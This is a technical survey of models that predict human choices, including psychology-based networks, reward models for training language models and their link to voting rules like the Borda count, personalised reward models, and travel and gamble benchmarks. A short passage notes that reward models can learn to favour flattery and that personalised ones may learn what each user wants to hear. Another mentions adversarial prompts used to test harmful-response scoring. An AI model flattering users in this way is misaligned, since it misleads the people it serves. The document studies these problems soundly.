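The model first multiplies the old memory by a factor $\alpha$, which makes it fade. It then subtracts the faded memory from the new input $x_t$. Psychologists call this difference a prediction error, and the model adds a fraction $\beta$ of it to the faded memory. If the memory of a machine's payout is 5 and $\alpha$ is 0.9, the memory fades to 4.5. If the machine now pays 10, the error is 5.5, and with $\beta$ at 0.4 the new memory is $4.5 + 0.4 \times 5.5 = 6.7$. The real model stores many associations at once, sets $\alpha$ and $\beta$ according to the current text, and stacks six layers of such memories.

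Binz and Schulz fitted CORE to seven million choices from 137 experiments in Psych-201, the successor to Psych-101. Dividing their total losses by the 597,873 held-out choices gives these figures:

| Model | Log loss per choice |
|---|---|
| CORE | 0.44 |
| CORE, storing inputs instead of prediction errors | 0.45 |
| CORE without forgetting | 0.46 |
| CORE with one layer | 0.60 |
| Transformer with matching dimensions, layers and heads | 0.55 |
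| Centaur | 0.65 |

CORE made better predictions than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies. Binz and Schulz don't report retraining Centaur on the new data, so CORE was probably trained on many experiments that were missing from Centaur's training data. The transformer, the type of network behind most language models, is a fairer comparison because it was trained on the same data as CORE. CORE made better predictions than the transformer in all 62 studies.

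Psychology's share of this success is less clear. Using several layers, which is standard practice in machine learning, mattered far more than anything else. Storing prediction errors, the idea most closely linked to theories of learning, improved the loss by less than 0.01. Binz and Schulz say that CORE's principles are interpretable but its computations aren't.

They also had CORE simulate participants and checked 67 effects that the original studies had found. It reproduced 50, including all 11 on exploration but only seven of 12 on language and social judgment. The failures included a decoy effect in consumer choice and a framing effect in moral dilemmas. CORE may lack the everyday knowledge that such questions require. The simulated experiments came from the same collection as the training data, so the results don't show how well CORE would predict effects in new experiments.

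### Following one person across tasks

Neither Centaur nor CORE has learned much about each person as a whole. Binz and colleagues note that Psych-101 contains little information about individual differences, and they want to add age, personality and socioeconomic status to the prompts. Other developers have fine-tuned models on large social surveys that include such information. Oh and Gobet cite evidence that training on pairs of answers from different demographic groups improves predictions for individuals.

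A digital twin has to predict a person's choices in new kinds of task, not just continue a series of similar answers. For example, someone's choices between gambles would have to help predict which kidney patient they favour. Psych-101 and Psych-201 can't test this because neither follows the same person from one experiment to another.

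## Reward models trained on comparisons from people who disagree

The reward models that developers use to train language models are choice models too. If their scores misrepresent what people prefer, the error affects how the language models behave.

A reward model is usually a language model adapted to output one number. It takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. Developers fit it to raters' choices between pairs of responses by minimising the log loss of a Bradley-Terry model:

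$$-\sum \ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}}$$

Here $y^+$ is the response the rater picked and $y^-$ is the one they rejected. If the responses currently score 1.2 and 0.7, the model gives the rater's choice a probability of 62%, and training widens the gap between the scores. The formula has no term for the rater's identity, so each response has one score for all raters.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

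*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the instructions they followed. It proves that when raters disagree, the fitted shared scores rank responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that sums a response's vote shares against each of the other responses.

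Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses ABC, from best to worst, and 40% rank them BCA.

| Response | Share against A | Share against B | Share against C | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | | 0.4 | −1.24 |

Sixty percent of raters prefer A to B, but B has the higher Borda count because everyone prefers it to C. The reward model therefore scores B above A and predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when only 40% do. More data from the same raters won't correct this error.

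To see why, set the slope of the log loss to zero for response $i$. If raters compare every pair equally often, the best scores satisfy

$$\sum_{j \ne i} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sum_{j \ne i} P(i,j)$$

The right side is the Borda count. The left side is the total vote share that the model predicts for $i$, and a response with a higher score always has a higher predicted total. Ranking responses by score therefore gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count. Halpern and colleagues trace this equation to Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1929 to rank players in tournaments.

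The theorem requires unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and raters who are unaffected by the order in which they see two responses. The model must be able to give each response any score without changing the others. The loss must also have a finite minimum, which a small penalty on large scores guarantees.

Real training breaks some of these conditions, which can change the winner. If C makes up less than a fifth of the responses drawn for comparison, A gets the highest score. Adding paraphrases of A can also make it win. With four versions of A in the sample that raters like equally, each has a Borda count of 2.7, against 2.6 for B. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near-copies, but developers must first decide how to measure similarity.

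Some developers replace the individual votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. This leads to another voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many rivals they beat. A beats two rivals and B beats only one, so A now wins.

Reward models also can't score each response independently, because they use the same parameters for every response. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward computed as a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one response above another even when every rater prefers the second. This can happen because training fits the weights to all the comparisons at once, and the weights that best fit the other comparisons can misrank this pair.

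### Is the Borda winner a bad choice?

B is a reasonable compromise in the example, since everyone ranks it first or second and 40% of raters rank A last. Whether B is the better response depends on how strongly people feel, which their votes don't show.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for university. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of utility from reading about the grants and 20% gain 10. The average user gains 1.2 points, but 80% of users prefer answers without the information, so training discourages the chatbot from mentioning it.

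They also proved that, under mild conditions, the fitted scores rank responses by average utility if the differences between raters act like independent noise with the same distribution for every response. The grants don't meet the same-distribution assumption because opinions about them vary much more than opinions about most advice. Without such a condition, no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone.

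Borda's rule also rewards dishonest voting. If the 60% who favour A claim to rank B last, B's count falls from 1.4 to 0.8 and A wins.

The next stage of training can magnify a small gap in scores. Developers train the language model to produce responses with high scores while staying close to its original behaviour. In the ideal solution, each response's new probability is proportional to its original probability times $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the response's score and $\beta$ controls how strongly the scores count. If A and B start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 10, the gap of 0.31 makes the model give B about 21 times as often as A.

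### Predicting a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy is to predict a range of scores for each response. In one version, the model outputs an average $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

$$P(A,B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

This is Thurstone's formula with uncorrelated noise whose size can differ between responses. Another version assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores. It can reproduce the 60/40 example exactly: A scores 4 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4, B always scores 3, and C always scores 2. A developer can then see that A divides people and can choose B by comparing the low ends of the distributions.

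They tested the idea on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The reward models' training data didn't include which instructions applied to each comparison. They then used prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, each paired with a safe and a harmful response. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher for 25% of the prompts. Scoring responses by the low end of the predicted distribution cut this to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Scoring by the average of the same distribution raised it to 32%, so the improvement came from giving lower scores to responses that raters were likely to disagree about.

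The predicted distributions also showed that the data mixed two standards. In the version that predicts an average and a spread, the text explained 53% of the variation in scores on the combined data, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone. This is a favourable test because the two sets of instructions often conflict openly. Differences between raters who follow the same instructions may be harder to detect.

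*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also predicts a distribution of scores and shows that the Bradley-Terry model is a special case of its approach. Such models can show that a response is divisive but not who likes it. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) argues that these models average over raters and so ignore that one person's tastes carry over between comparisons.

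### Inferring a rater's type

We can use that fact only if the data show which answers came from the same rater. If half of the raters rank three responses ABC and half rank them CBA, raters split 50/50 on every pair. The same happens if they divide equally among all six possible rankings. We can distinguish these two populations if each rater compares both A with B and B with C, because everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C in the first population, but only a third of them do in the second.

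*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that comparisons of pairs can't in general identify hidden types of rater, and that raters must rank at least three responses for those types to be identifiable. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons per rater are enough, given assumptions about how rewards depend on the responses' features.

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) was an early attempt to infer a rater's type. Its model, VPL, turns a few of a rater's comparisons into a short list of numbers describing that rater, which the reward model uses as an extra input. VPL beat ordinary reward models, but the tests used synthetic preferences because large, realistic datasets from diverse users didn't exist.

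Many tests still use invented users. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) evaluates reward models on three common benchmarks. Two construct users who care about different qualities of a response, and the third simulates users by combining existing reward models. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) also combined reward models to simulate five users. It gave each model 50 examples of a user's choices and tested it on pairs made from that user's highest- and lowest-ranked responses. A single reward model was 92.4% accurate, which leaves little room for personalisation to improve accuracy. Two models that mix several sets of scores became less accurate after adapting to a user.

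Real raters are much harder to predict. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, built a benchmark from 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots, and 723 participants in PRISM, an international study of people's conversations with language models. Their own method, SynthesizeMe, works in three steps:

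1. A language model guesses why a user made each choice. The method keeps the explanations that help predict the user's other choices.
2. The language model writes a description of the user from these explanations.
3. The method adds the user's most informative past choices to the description and uses both as a prompt.

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, compared several methods on PRISM and on summaries of Reddit posts. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, gives rater $i$ a weighted sum of shared base scores:

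$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_k w_{ik}\, \phi_k(x,y)$$

The main version uses only two base scores. Every new rater starts with the same weights, and the model adjusts them slightly to fit that rater's few comparisons. Training chooses the starting weights and base scores so that this adjustment improves predictions of the rater's other choices. The starting weights act much like the group average in a hierarchical model.

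The table shows accuracy for raters whose choices the researchers hadn't used in the main training. The first column of results is from Ryan and colleagues' benchmark, with an 8-billion-parameter language model, and the other two are from Cai and colleagues.

| Model | How it uses a rater's comparisons | PRISM, 2025 | PRISM, 2026 | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley-Terry | It doesn't | 64.3% | 64.2% | 67.8% |
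| VPL | Turns them into a short list of numbers | 58.2% | 64.0% | 67.7% |
| PAL | Places the rater between a few typical raters | 54.2% | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| SynthesizeMe, with a fine-tuned reward model | Writes a description and picks examples | 62.7% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | Adjusts the weights on shared scores | | 64.9% | 69.0% |

A single pooled score matched or beat nearly all the personalised models. Some of its large lead in the first column comes from more training data, since Ryan and colleagues fitted it to the unfiltered datasets. Cai and colleagues compared the models more evenly and found small differences. Meta Reward Modeling reached 65.2% on PRISM and 69.6% on Reddit when it started from a newer pretrained reward model, so those results can't be fairly compared with those of methods that used the older one.

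Raters in Cai and colleagues' PRISM data had only six conversations each on average, and the researchers kept half of these for testing. Personalisation helps more when the model is weak to begin with or the user's history is longer. Ryan and colleagues prompted a large language model to judge responses without fitting it to the raters' choices. SynthesizeMe improved this model's accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 57% to 62%. Each additional comparison from a user added about 0.8 percentage points.

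Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable, because raters don't always give the same answer when asked the same question twice. To find the highest accuracy a model could reach on PRISM or Reddit, researchers would need to ask the same raters some of the questions again.

Cai and colleagues also want reward models to serve unusual users well. Their method was only 38% accurate for the worst-predicted tenth of PRISM users, which is worse than guessing but only weak evidence that the model predicts a particular group of people poorly. Each person had few test questions, so luck will put some users far below the average. If every user were 65% predictable and answered ten test questions, the bottom tenth would average about 37%.

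### Preferences without a single score

Personalised models give each rater a separate score for every response. Another approach keeps the pooled votes but drops the single score, so that the model can represent a cycle. The General Preference Model, which *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) and *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both describe, gives each response a list of numbers. In the simplest version there are two numbers per response, and the advantage of A over B is

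$$s(A,B) = a_1 b_2 - a_2 b_1$$

Swapping the responses reverses the sign. The logit formula then turns the advantage into a probability.

If the second number is always 1, the formula reduces to $a_1 - b_1$, the ordinary Bradley-Terry gap. The formula produces a cycle when the three responses are equally spaced around a circle centred on the origin. With a radius of about 0.89, each response has an advantage of $\ln 2$ over the next, so the model predicts that two thirds of raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as in the three-group public from the beginning. The earlier logit with pulls could also fit this pattern, but it needed a separate number for each pair. Here a neural network computes each response's numbers from its text, so the model can also compare responses that no rater has seen.

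Clear cycles are hard to find in one person's preferences, but pooled votes can form a cycle even if nobody's preferences do. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* therefore separates the part of the votes that a single score can explain from the part that forms cycles.

When preferences form a cycle, there is no single best response to train towards. Nash learning from human feedback instead looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average. For the three-group public, the model should give each response a third of the time. If one response beats all the others, the model should always give that one. In the 60/40 example that response is A, so the method reverses the Borda result and gives 40% of raters the response they like least.

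Halpern and colleagues give a mathematical argument for this method. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each rater's choices follow a logit model with sensitivity $\eta$ to differences in utility. When $\eta$ is large, the best response can have an average utility about $\eta$ times as high as the Borda winner's, and possibly more. For Nash learning, that ratio is at most about $\eta/2$, and no method that uses one anonymous comparison per rater can guarantee a lower one. These worst-case results don't show which method would please more people in practice.

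### What people choose and what they want

All these models assume that a rater's choices reveal what the rater wants, apart from random errors. But raters can also make the same mistake repeatedly. If they tend to pick flattering responses, the reward model learns to score flattery highly, whether they value it or are fooled by it. Ryan and colleagues warn that personalised models could make this worse by learning what each user most wants to hear.

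Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that infers people's goals from their behaviour, faces the same problem. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application of this approach. A model with 360 million parameters learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved a measure of route quality by 16% to 24%. To infer these preferences, the method had to assume that the travellers were reasonably good at choosing routes.

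Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we can't avoid such assumptions. They divide a person into a reward function $R$, which describes what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. Together these produce the person's behaviour, $\pi$:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

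An observer sees only $\pi$. Suppose a student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and still hands it in late. Several combinations fit this behaviour:

| What the student wants | How the student turns wants into actions |
|---|---|
| To finish on time and sleep well | Plans sensibly but underestimates how long work takes |
| To do exactly what they did | Always chooses what they want most |
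| Nothing | Acts this way whatever they want |
| To avoid doing what they did | Always chooses what they want least |

More observations don't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, and any reward function still fits if we choose the planner to match. Acting on the wrong reward function could do great harm, since the student in the last row wants the opposite of what the student in the second row wants.

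Scientists usually choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Their argument has three steps:

1. Running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour, so no combination can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. The last three rows of the table need little more than a record of the behaviour. For example, the second adds only an instruction to reward whatever the person did. They are therefore close to the simplest possible.
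3. A realistic account has to specify how strong each bias is and what counts as a bias, so it is probably more complex.

The first two steps follow for any programming language that can express these basic operations briefly. The third is a conjecture. The simplicity rule would still fail even if describing people's real goals and biases were the shortest way to describe their behaviour. We can reverse both parts of the realistic account, so that the student wants to be late and tired but plans in a way that defeats those wants, and this adds only a few symbols while predicting the same behaviour. The rule could separate the two accounts only by those few symbols, and their number depends on the programming language.

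All the combinations lead to the same predictions, so this matters to anyone who wants to help people get what they want, but not to a forecaster who only wants to predict choices.

### Adding assumptions and other evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of solving the problem. People often agree about when someone has made a mistake, so they must share some assumptions about what others want and how they plan. An AI system would need similar assumptions.

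Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to add as few assumptions as possible. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough, because someone could consistently do the opposite of what they want. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to rational or that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

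They tested both versions on simulated people who moved around a grid with biases such as overconfidence and short-sightedness. A neural network learned how these people planned and then inferred what they wanted. Learning the biases helped somewhat, but the network's own planning errors outweighed that benefit. An exact model of a roughly rational person did better, even when it was slightly wrong about the biases.

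Biases can help an observer infer a person's preferences if the observer models them correctly. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone walking near a hole with a reward on either side of it. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the one they prefer. But *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that real people's behaviour differs from what the standard models assume. This is a more serious problem when the goal is to learn a person's preferences than when it is only to imitate the person.

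Another option is to build biases known from psychology into the model. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that people have stable utilities but perceive them with noise, and so also compare the options feature by feature. A decoy can then change someone's choice without changing what they want. On four datasets of human choices about hotels, voting districts, cars and rented homes, this model's log loss was 1% to 6% lower than the Bradley-Terry model's. A logit whose weights depend on the average features of the options did better on two of the four. The improvement over Bradley-Terry supports the paper's account of how people choose, but it can't confirm that the inferred utilities are what people want, because other combinations of utilities and biases would fit equally well.

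Halpern and colleagues note that the time a rater takes to choose can show how strongly they prefer one response, which the choice alone doesn't. Researchers can also ask people to reconsider their choices, as the second kidney study did with its pop-up window. But someone still has to decide whether a reconsidered answer is closer to what a person wants than the first one, because the choices don't show which is closer.

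## The approaches compared on the same data

Fitting every model to the same choices lets researchers determine which one predicts better, though not what people want. Even then, a model can predict best because of how the researchers set it up rather than because it describes people well.

### Editing features before adding them up

Many people in the kidney interviews simplified a feature before using it. Cousins and colleagues built a two-stage model to capture this. The person first edits each feature, then adds up the edited values and compares the totals:

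$$H(x_1, x_2) = \sigma\left(\sum_k \left[h_k(x_{1k}) - h_k(x_{2k})\right]\right)$$

Here $h_k$ is the editing function for feature $k$, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve such as the logit's. Suppose someone gives 1 point for having any dependents and 0.1 points for each year gained. A patient with two dependents and 10 years to gain scores 2. A patient with one dependent and 15 years to gain scores 2.5, so under the logit curve there is a 62% chance that the person chooses this patient. An ordinary weighted sum would have to add extra points for the second dependent.

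If every editing function is a straight line, the model is an ordinary logit. In a more flexible version, one feature can change how the person edits the others. For example, years gained might count only for patients without dependents. This version amounts to adding a small decision tree that determines which editing functions apply.

Cousins and colleagues derive the model from axioms, which in plain words are:

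- Swapping the positions of the two patients doesn't change who gets the kidney.
- The probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C are enough to calculate the probability of choosing A over C.
- For any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there is a possible rival whom that patient would beat with that probability.
- The effect of changing two features together follows from the effects of changing each one alone.

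The first three axioms imply that a single utility scale explains all of a person's choices. Roughly, the proof uses a chain of patients in which the person prefers each one to the next by the same small margin. The number of steps between two patients measures the utility gap between them. The fourth axiom makes utility a sum over features, and a weaker version gives the model in which one feature changes how the person edits the others.

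Cousins and colleagues stress that their axioms are weaker than the classical ones, but together the first three still rule out cycles, so the model can't fully represent someone who strictly tallies features. They accept that people sometimes break the axioms, and that the model may describe how people would like to decide more than how they actually decide.

### One model for each person

They tested the model on data from the kidney experiments of Boerstler and colleagues, using 15 people from Study One (about 383 answers each) and 40 from Study Two (about 330 each). They fitted every model separately to each person. The table shows the average share of held-out answers that each model predicted correctly, with standard deviations in brackets.

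| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 0.90 (0.06) | 0.90 (0.05) | 0.89 (0.10) |
| Logistic model | 0.90 (0.06) | 0.89 (0.05) | 0.85 (0.07) |
| Small neural network | 0.89 (0.05) | 0.86 (0.06) | 0.87 (0.08) |
| Random forest | 0.86 (0.05) | 0.85 (0.04) | 0.87 (0.08) |
| Single decision tree | 0.83 (0.06) | 0.79 (0.06) | 0.82 (0.11) |
| Bradley-Terry with neural network utilities | 0.90 (0.06) | 0.78 (0.06) | 0.77 (0.06) |

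In Study Two, the two-stage model's lead over the logistic model was only about one answer out of the roughly 99 in each person's test set, and the two models had similar accuracy for every participant. The overlapping spreads don't prove that the models are equally good, because they mostly reflect how much people differ in predictability, and every model was tested on the same people.

There may also be little room for improvement, because people sometimes contradicted themselves when they saw the same pair again. Cousins and colleagues removed the repeated pairs, so the highest achievable score on the remaining pairs is unknown, but 0.90 could be close to it.

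The single decision tree did much worse, but this is only weak evidence that people don't decide by asking a few questions in order. In Study Two, the tree had only about 230 answers per person to learn from. It also received each patient's features separately, while the logistic model received the differences between the patients. A tree that can test only one patient's gain at a time, such as whether the first patient gains at least two decades, needs several tests to work out which patient gains more. A logistic model can subtract one gain from the other within its weighted sum, and a second logistic model that also received the features separately still scored 0.89 and 0.88.

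The two-stage model's main advantage is what its curves show about a person. For one participant in Study One, dependents and drinking mattered most, and past crimes hardly mattered. The step from no dependents to one counted far more than the step from one to two, and years gained counted only for patients without dependents. A logistic model can't show either of the last two patterns. But it was nearly as accurate for this participant, at 0.76 compared with 0.78, so the predictions give little reason to prefer either description.

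Simulated people help here because the researchers know the rule each one follows. One simulated person gives a patient a point for having more years to gain than the other patient, a point for having any dependents and a point for having waited more than six years, then adds random noise to the difference between the two patients' points. From 1,000 choices, the two-stage model recovered the jumps at one dependent and at six years. It was right 76% of the time, compared with 74% for the logistic model and 68% for the tree. No model could do very well on these choices, because even the best forecast is right only half the time when the two patients' points are tied and 84% of the time when they differ by one point.

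The two-stage model beat the logistic model and the neural network for four of the five simulated people. The exception was a strict tallier, as one would expect from the axioms. The test favoured the two-stage model because the simulated people's rules came from the same interviews that had inspired it.

### Five rules and four learning methods

Cao, Nock and Davis (2026), in *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making*, simulated a wider range of choosers. Each followed one of five rules, and each choice was between two options with randomly drawn features. The researchers compared a plain logit with three more flexible methods:

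- An additive model, which replaces each weight with a smooth curve.
- A neural network that scores both options with the same weights and then compares them.
- A Gaussian process, which predicts each choice from the most similar choices it has seen.

In one experiment, the models learned from 300 choices between options with 2 to 15 features. In another, they learned from 10 to 100 choices between options with four features. The last column shows the best average score in the smaller experiment, converted to log loss, where guessing scores 0.69.

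| Rule | Best with 300 choices | Best with 10 to 100 choices | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Additive model | Additive model | 0.37 |
| Weighted sum with flattened features | Gaussian process | Additive model | 0.42 |
| Closeness to an ideal value | Gaussian process | Gaussian process | 0.68 |
| Lexicographic semiorder | Neural network | Additive model | 0.16 |
| Linear ballistic accumulator | Additive model | Gaussian process | 0.54 |

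No method was best for every rule. For people who prefer features close to an ideal value, such as a medium-sized car, even the best method barely beat guessing. One reason is that two options are often about equally far from the ideal, so noise decides many of the choices.

The plain logit did worse than the additive model even on the weighted sum, which is odd because the logit's formula is correct for that rule. The difference is probably because the additive model's fitting method penalises extreme estimates and the logit's didn't. A logit with a penalty might have done as well.

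Adding features made some rules easier to predict and others harder. Going from two features to 15 lowered the error score for the weighted sum by between 24% and 41%, depending on the method, probably because the utility gaps are larger relative to the noise. The score rose by between 49% and 92% for the semiorder, presumably because the models had to find the most important feature among more candidates, and more than doubled for the accumulator.

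Every method predicted better on every rule with 100 training choices than with 10, though the Gaussian process improved by only 6% on the ideal-value rule. Noisier choosers were generally harder to predict. When Cao and colleagues replaced fully random choosers with the most consistent ones, the score (lower is better) fell by 31% to 55% for three of the four rules they tested this way. On the ideal-value rule, the logit and the neural network predicted consistent choosers no better than random ones.

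The next test of the same methods used a survey in which 822 people each chose 16 times between two energy policies. The models learned from ten of each person's choices and predicted the other six. The neural network had the best average score, just ahead of the Gaussian process. The additive model came last, although it had won most often in the simulations.

The logit's score is hard to compare with the others. For 642 of the 822 people, it gave some choice a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so it had no valid score. This happens when someone's few choices are too easy to fit and the weights grow without limit. Like the neural network, the logit most often got five or six of the six choices right. It would suit a forecaster who only wants to know which option is likelier, but its probabilities were unusable for most people. Cao and colleagues didn't test random forests or boosted trees.

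### A benchmark of 105 travel models

Those methods had to learn from ten choices per person. Travel researchers usually pool many people's trips, which gives flexible models far more data. *Comparing hundreds of machine learning classifiers and discrete choice models* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2021) tested 105 models on travel surveys from the United States, London and Singapore, using samples of 1,000 to 100,000 observations. Neural networks were right 57.8% of the time on average, random forests 57.1%, and plain, nested and mixed logit 54.4% as a group. The table shows how well selected models predicted the way people travelled.

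| Model | United States | London | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted one-question trees | 54.4% | 76.6% | 58.3% |
| Gradient boosting | 51.3% | 74.3% | 55.5% |
| Best neural network | 48.3% | 73.9% | 55.6% |
| Logistic regression with a penalty | 49.2% | 73.1% | Not in the top ten |
| Nested logit | 46.7% | 69.3% | 52.7% |
| Plain logit | 46.6% | 69.2% | 52.6% |
| Mixed logit | 42.5% | 69.8% | 52.0% |

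As in the energy survey, how researchers fit a logit can matter about as much as whether they use one. Logistic regression with a penalty uses essentially the same formula as the plain logit, but in London it closed about three quarters of the gap between the plain logit and gradient boosting. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is due to the penalty itself and to choice modellers' habit of using fewer terms.

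The comparison was especially unfair to mixed logit. The researchers fitted it only to samples of 1,000, because larger ones took more than ten hours. They let people differ in their general liking for each way of travelling but not in how much they cared about time or cost, and they treated trips by the same person as unrelated. Slow fitting is a real drawback of logit models, though. The three logits took eight minutes to fit on average, while random forests took less than a second even with 100,000 observations.

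The ranking changed with sample size. With 1,000 observations, a large neural network predicted 51.4% of choices correctly, compared with 52.7% for the plain logit. With 10,000 observations, the network was more accurate, at 59.4% to the logit's 55.2%, and with 100,000 the figures were 62.6% and 55.8%. If some travellers had trips in both the training and test data, the flexible models may also have gained accuracy by using traits to identify individual travellers.

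The American task was also unusual in counting cars, SUVs and vans as different ways of travelling, so a model had to predict which kind of vehicle someone drove. A model that always answered "car" would have been right 45.3% of the time, almost as often as the plain logit.

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2023) later analysed the same experiments in *Comparing hundreds of machine learning and discrete choice models*. They drew pairs of models, recorded which was more accurate, and used the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate the strength of each model family from these comparisons. Neural networks and ensembles of trees were still significantly stronger than the logits. But the dataset, the inputs and the type of choice explained accuracy better than the type of model did, and a good deal of randomness remained. The researchers also collected results from 35 earlier studies, in which a traditional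 choice model tied for most accurate once and never ranked first alone.

All these rankings use percentage accuracy, because some of the 105 models don't produce probabilities. Log loss also misses some differences between models, since it uses only the probability of the option the person chose. Suppose two models each give a bus passenger a 50% chance of taking the bus. One gives the train 40% and the car 10%, and the other reverses those figures. Their log loss is the same, but a road planner would get very different forecasts of car traffic from them.

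Muñoz, Hess and colleagues (2026), in *Using machine learning metrics to provide deeper insights*, propose a table that shows, for the people who chose each option, the average probability that the model assigned to every option. They found that models with similar log-likelihoods could produce substantially different tables, and that the errors for particular options could change when they tested the models on new data.

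### Moving to a new group of people

In the travel benchmark, the training and test data always came from the same survey. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, studied how well models predict when the training and test data come from different sources. They collected data on 44 groups of participants from 14 papers. The participants had stated the sure amount of money they considered as good as each of various two-outcome gambles. The researchers compared expected utility and prospect theory with two flexible methods, a random forest and kernel regression, which predicts from similar gambles.

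Within a group, both flexible methods beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 cases, but not by much. Prospect theory's error averaged 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's averaged 1.21 times.

The researchers then fitted each model to one group and used it to predict another. They divided the model's error by the lowest error that any of the methods achieved when fitted directly to the second group, so a score of 1 is ideal. The middle 90% of scores ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The forest often transferred well, but its failures were much worse than prospect theory's.

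The evidence suggests that the forest transferred worse because the gambles changed between groups. Its flexibility is a less likely explanation, since prospect theory is also very flexible on such gambles. Thirty of the groups came from one study of 30 countries, 29 of which used the same 27 gambles. Among these groups, the flexible and economic models had almost identical transfer errors. People in different countries valued the same gambles differently, but this reduced every model's accuracy about equally.

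Andrews and colleagues illustrate the difference with two gambles. One group values a 50% chance of \$10 at \$3. Expected utility can fit this exactly with a suitably curved utility function, and so can a decision tree that predicts \$3 for everything. If a second group values the same gamble at \$4, both models are wrong by \$1. Now suppose a third group faces a gamble with a 10% chance of \$20 and a 90% chance of \$10, and values it at \$11. Expected utility predicts just under \$11, because its formula relates the new prizes to the old ones, while the tree still predicts \$3.

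The 44 groups followed this pattern. In three of them, every gamble had the same two prizes and only the chances varied, so a random forest trained on one of these groups couldn't learn how prizes affect value. Its transfer error was then about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.4 times when it was trained on one of the other groups. Training on three groups instead of one narrowed the gap.

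Thomas and colleagues found dataset bias in choices between gambles, so behaviour can also shift between groups, and a theory's formula doesn't correct for that. A forecaster with little data from a new group should therefore check whether the options are also new. A flexible model may transfer as well as a theory when the options are familiar, but the theory is the safer choice when they are new, at least for gambles like these.

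### Where economic models are nearly complete

The economic models predicted valuations within each group almost as well as the flexible methods did, but this isn't true of every task. Liang sorts earlier comparisons by how close economic models came to flexible ones:

| Task | Economic models |
|---|---|
| Valuing gambles with two or three outcomes and known chances | Nearly complete |
| Choosing between risky options with two or three equally likely outcomes | Nearly complete |
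| Average cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted to exploit the other | Nearly complete |
| Valuing gambles with unknown chances | Far short |
| First moves in games | Far short |
| Repeated play of one game | Far short |
| The share of people choosing each gamble in a pair | Far short |

Liang considers it an open question what separates the two groups of tasks. The type of task can't fully explain the difference, because prospect theory was nearly complete for the simpler choices between gambles in HAB22 but not for those in Peterson and colleagues' large online dataset (last row). The variety of gambles may therefore matter more than whether people choose or state a value.

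A theory can also predict poorly because it lacks one idea. In a game that people played repeatedly, a leading model of learning was only about 30% complete. Researchers examined the inputs that a more accurate learned model used and found that players sorted their possible moves into two classes and tended not to repeat moves from the same class. Once they added this pattern to the theory, it predicted as well as the best learned model.

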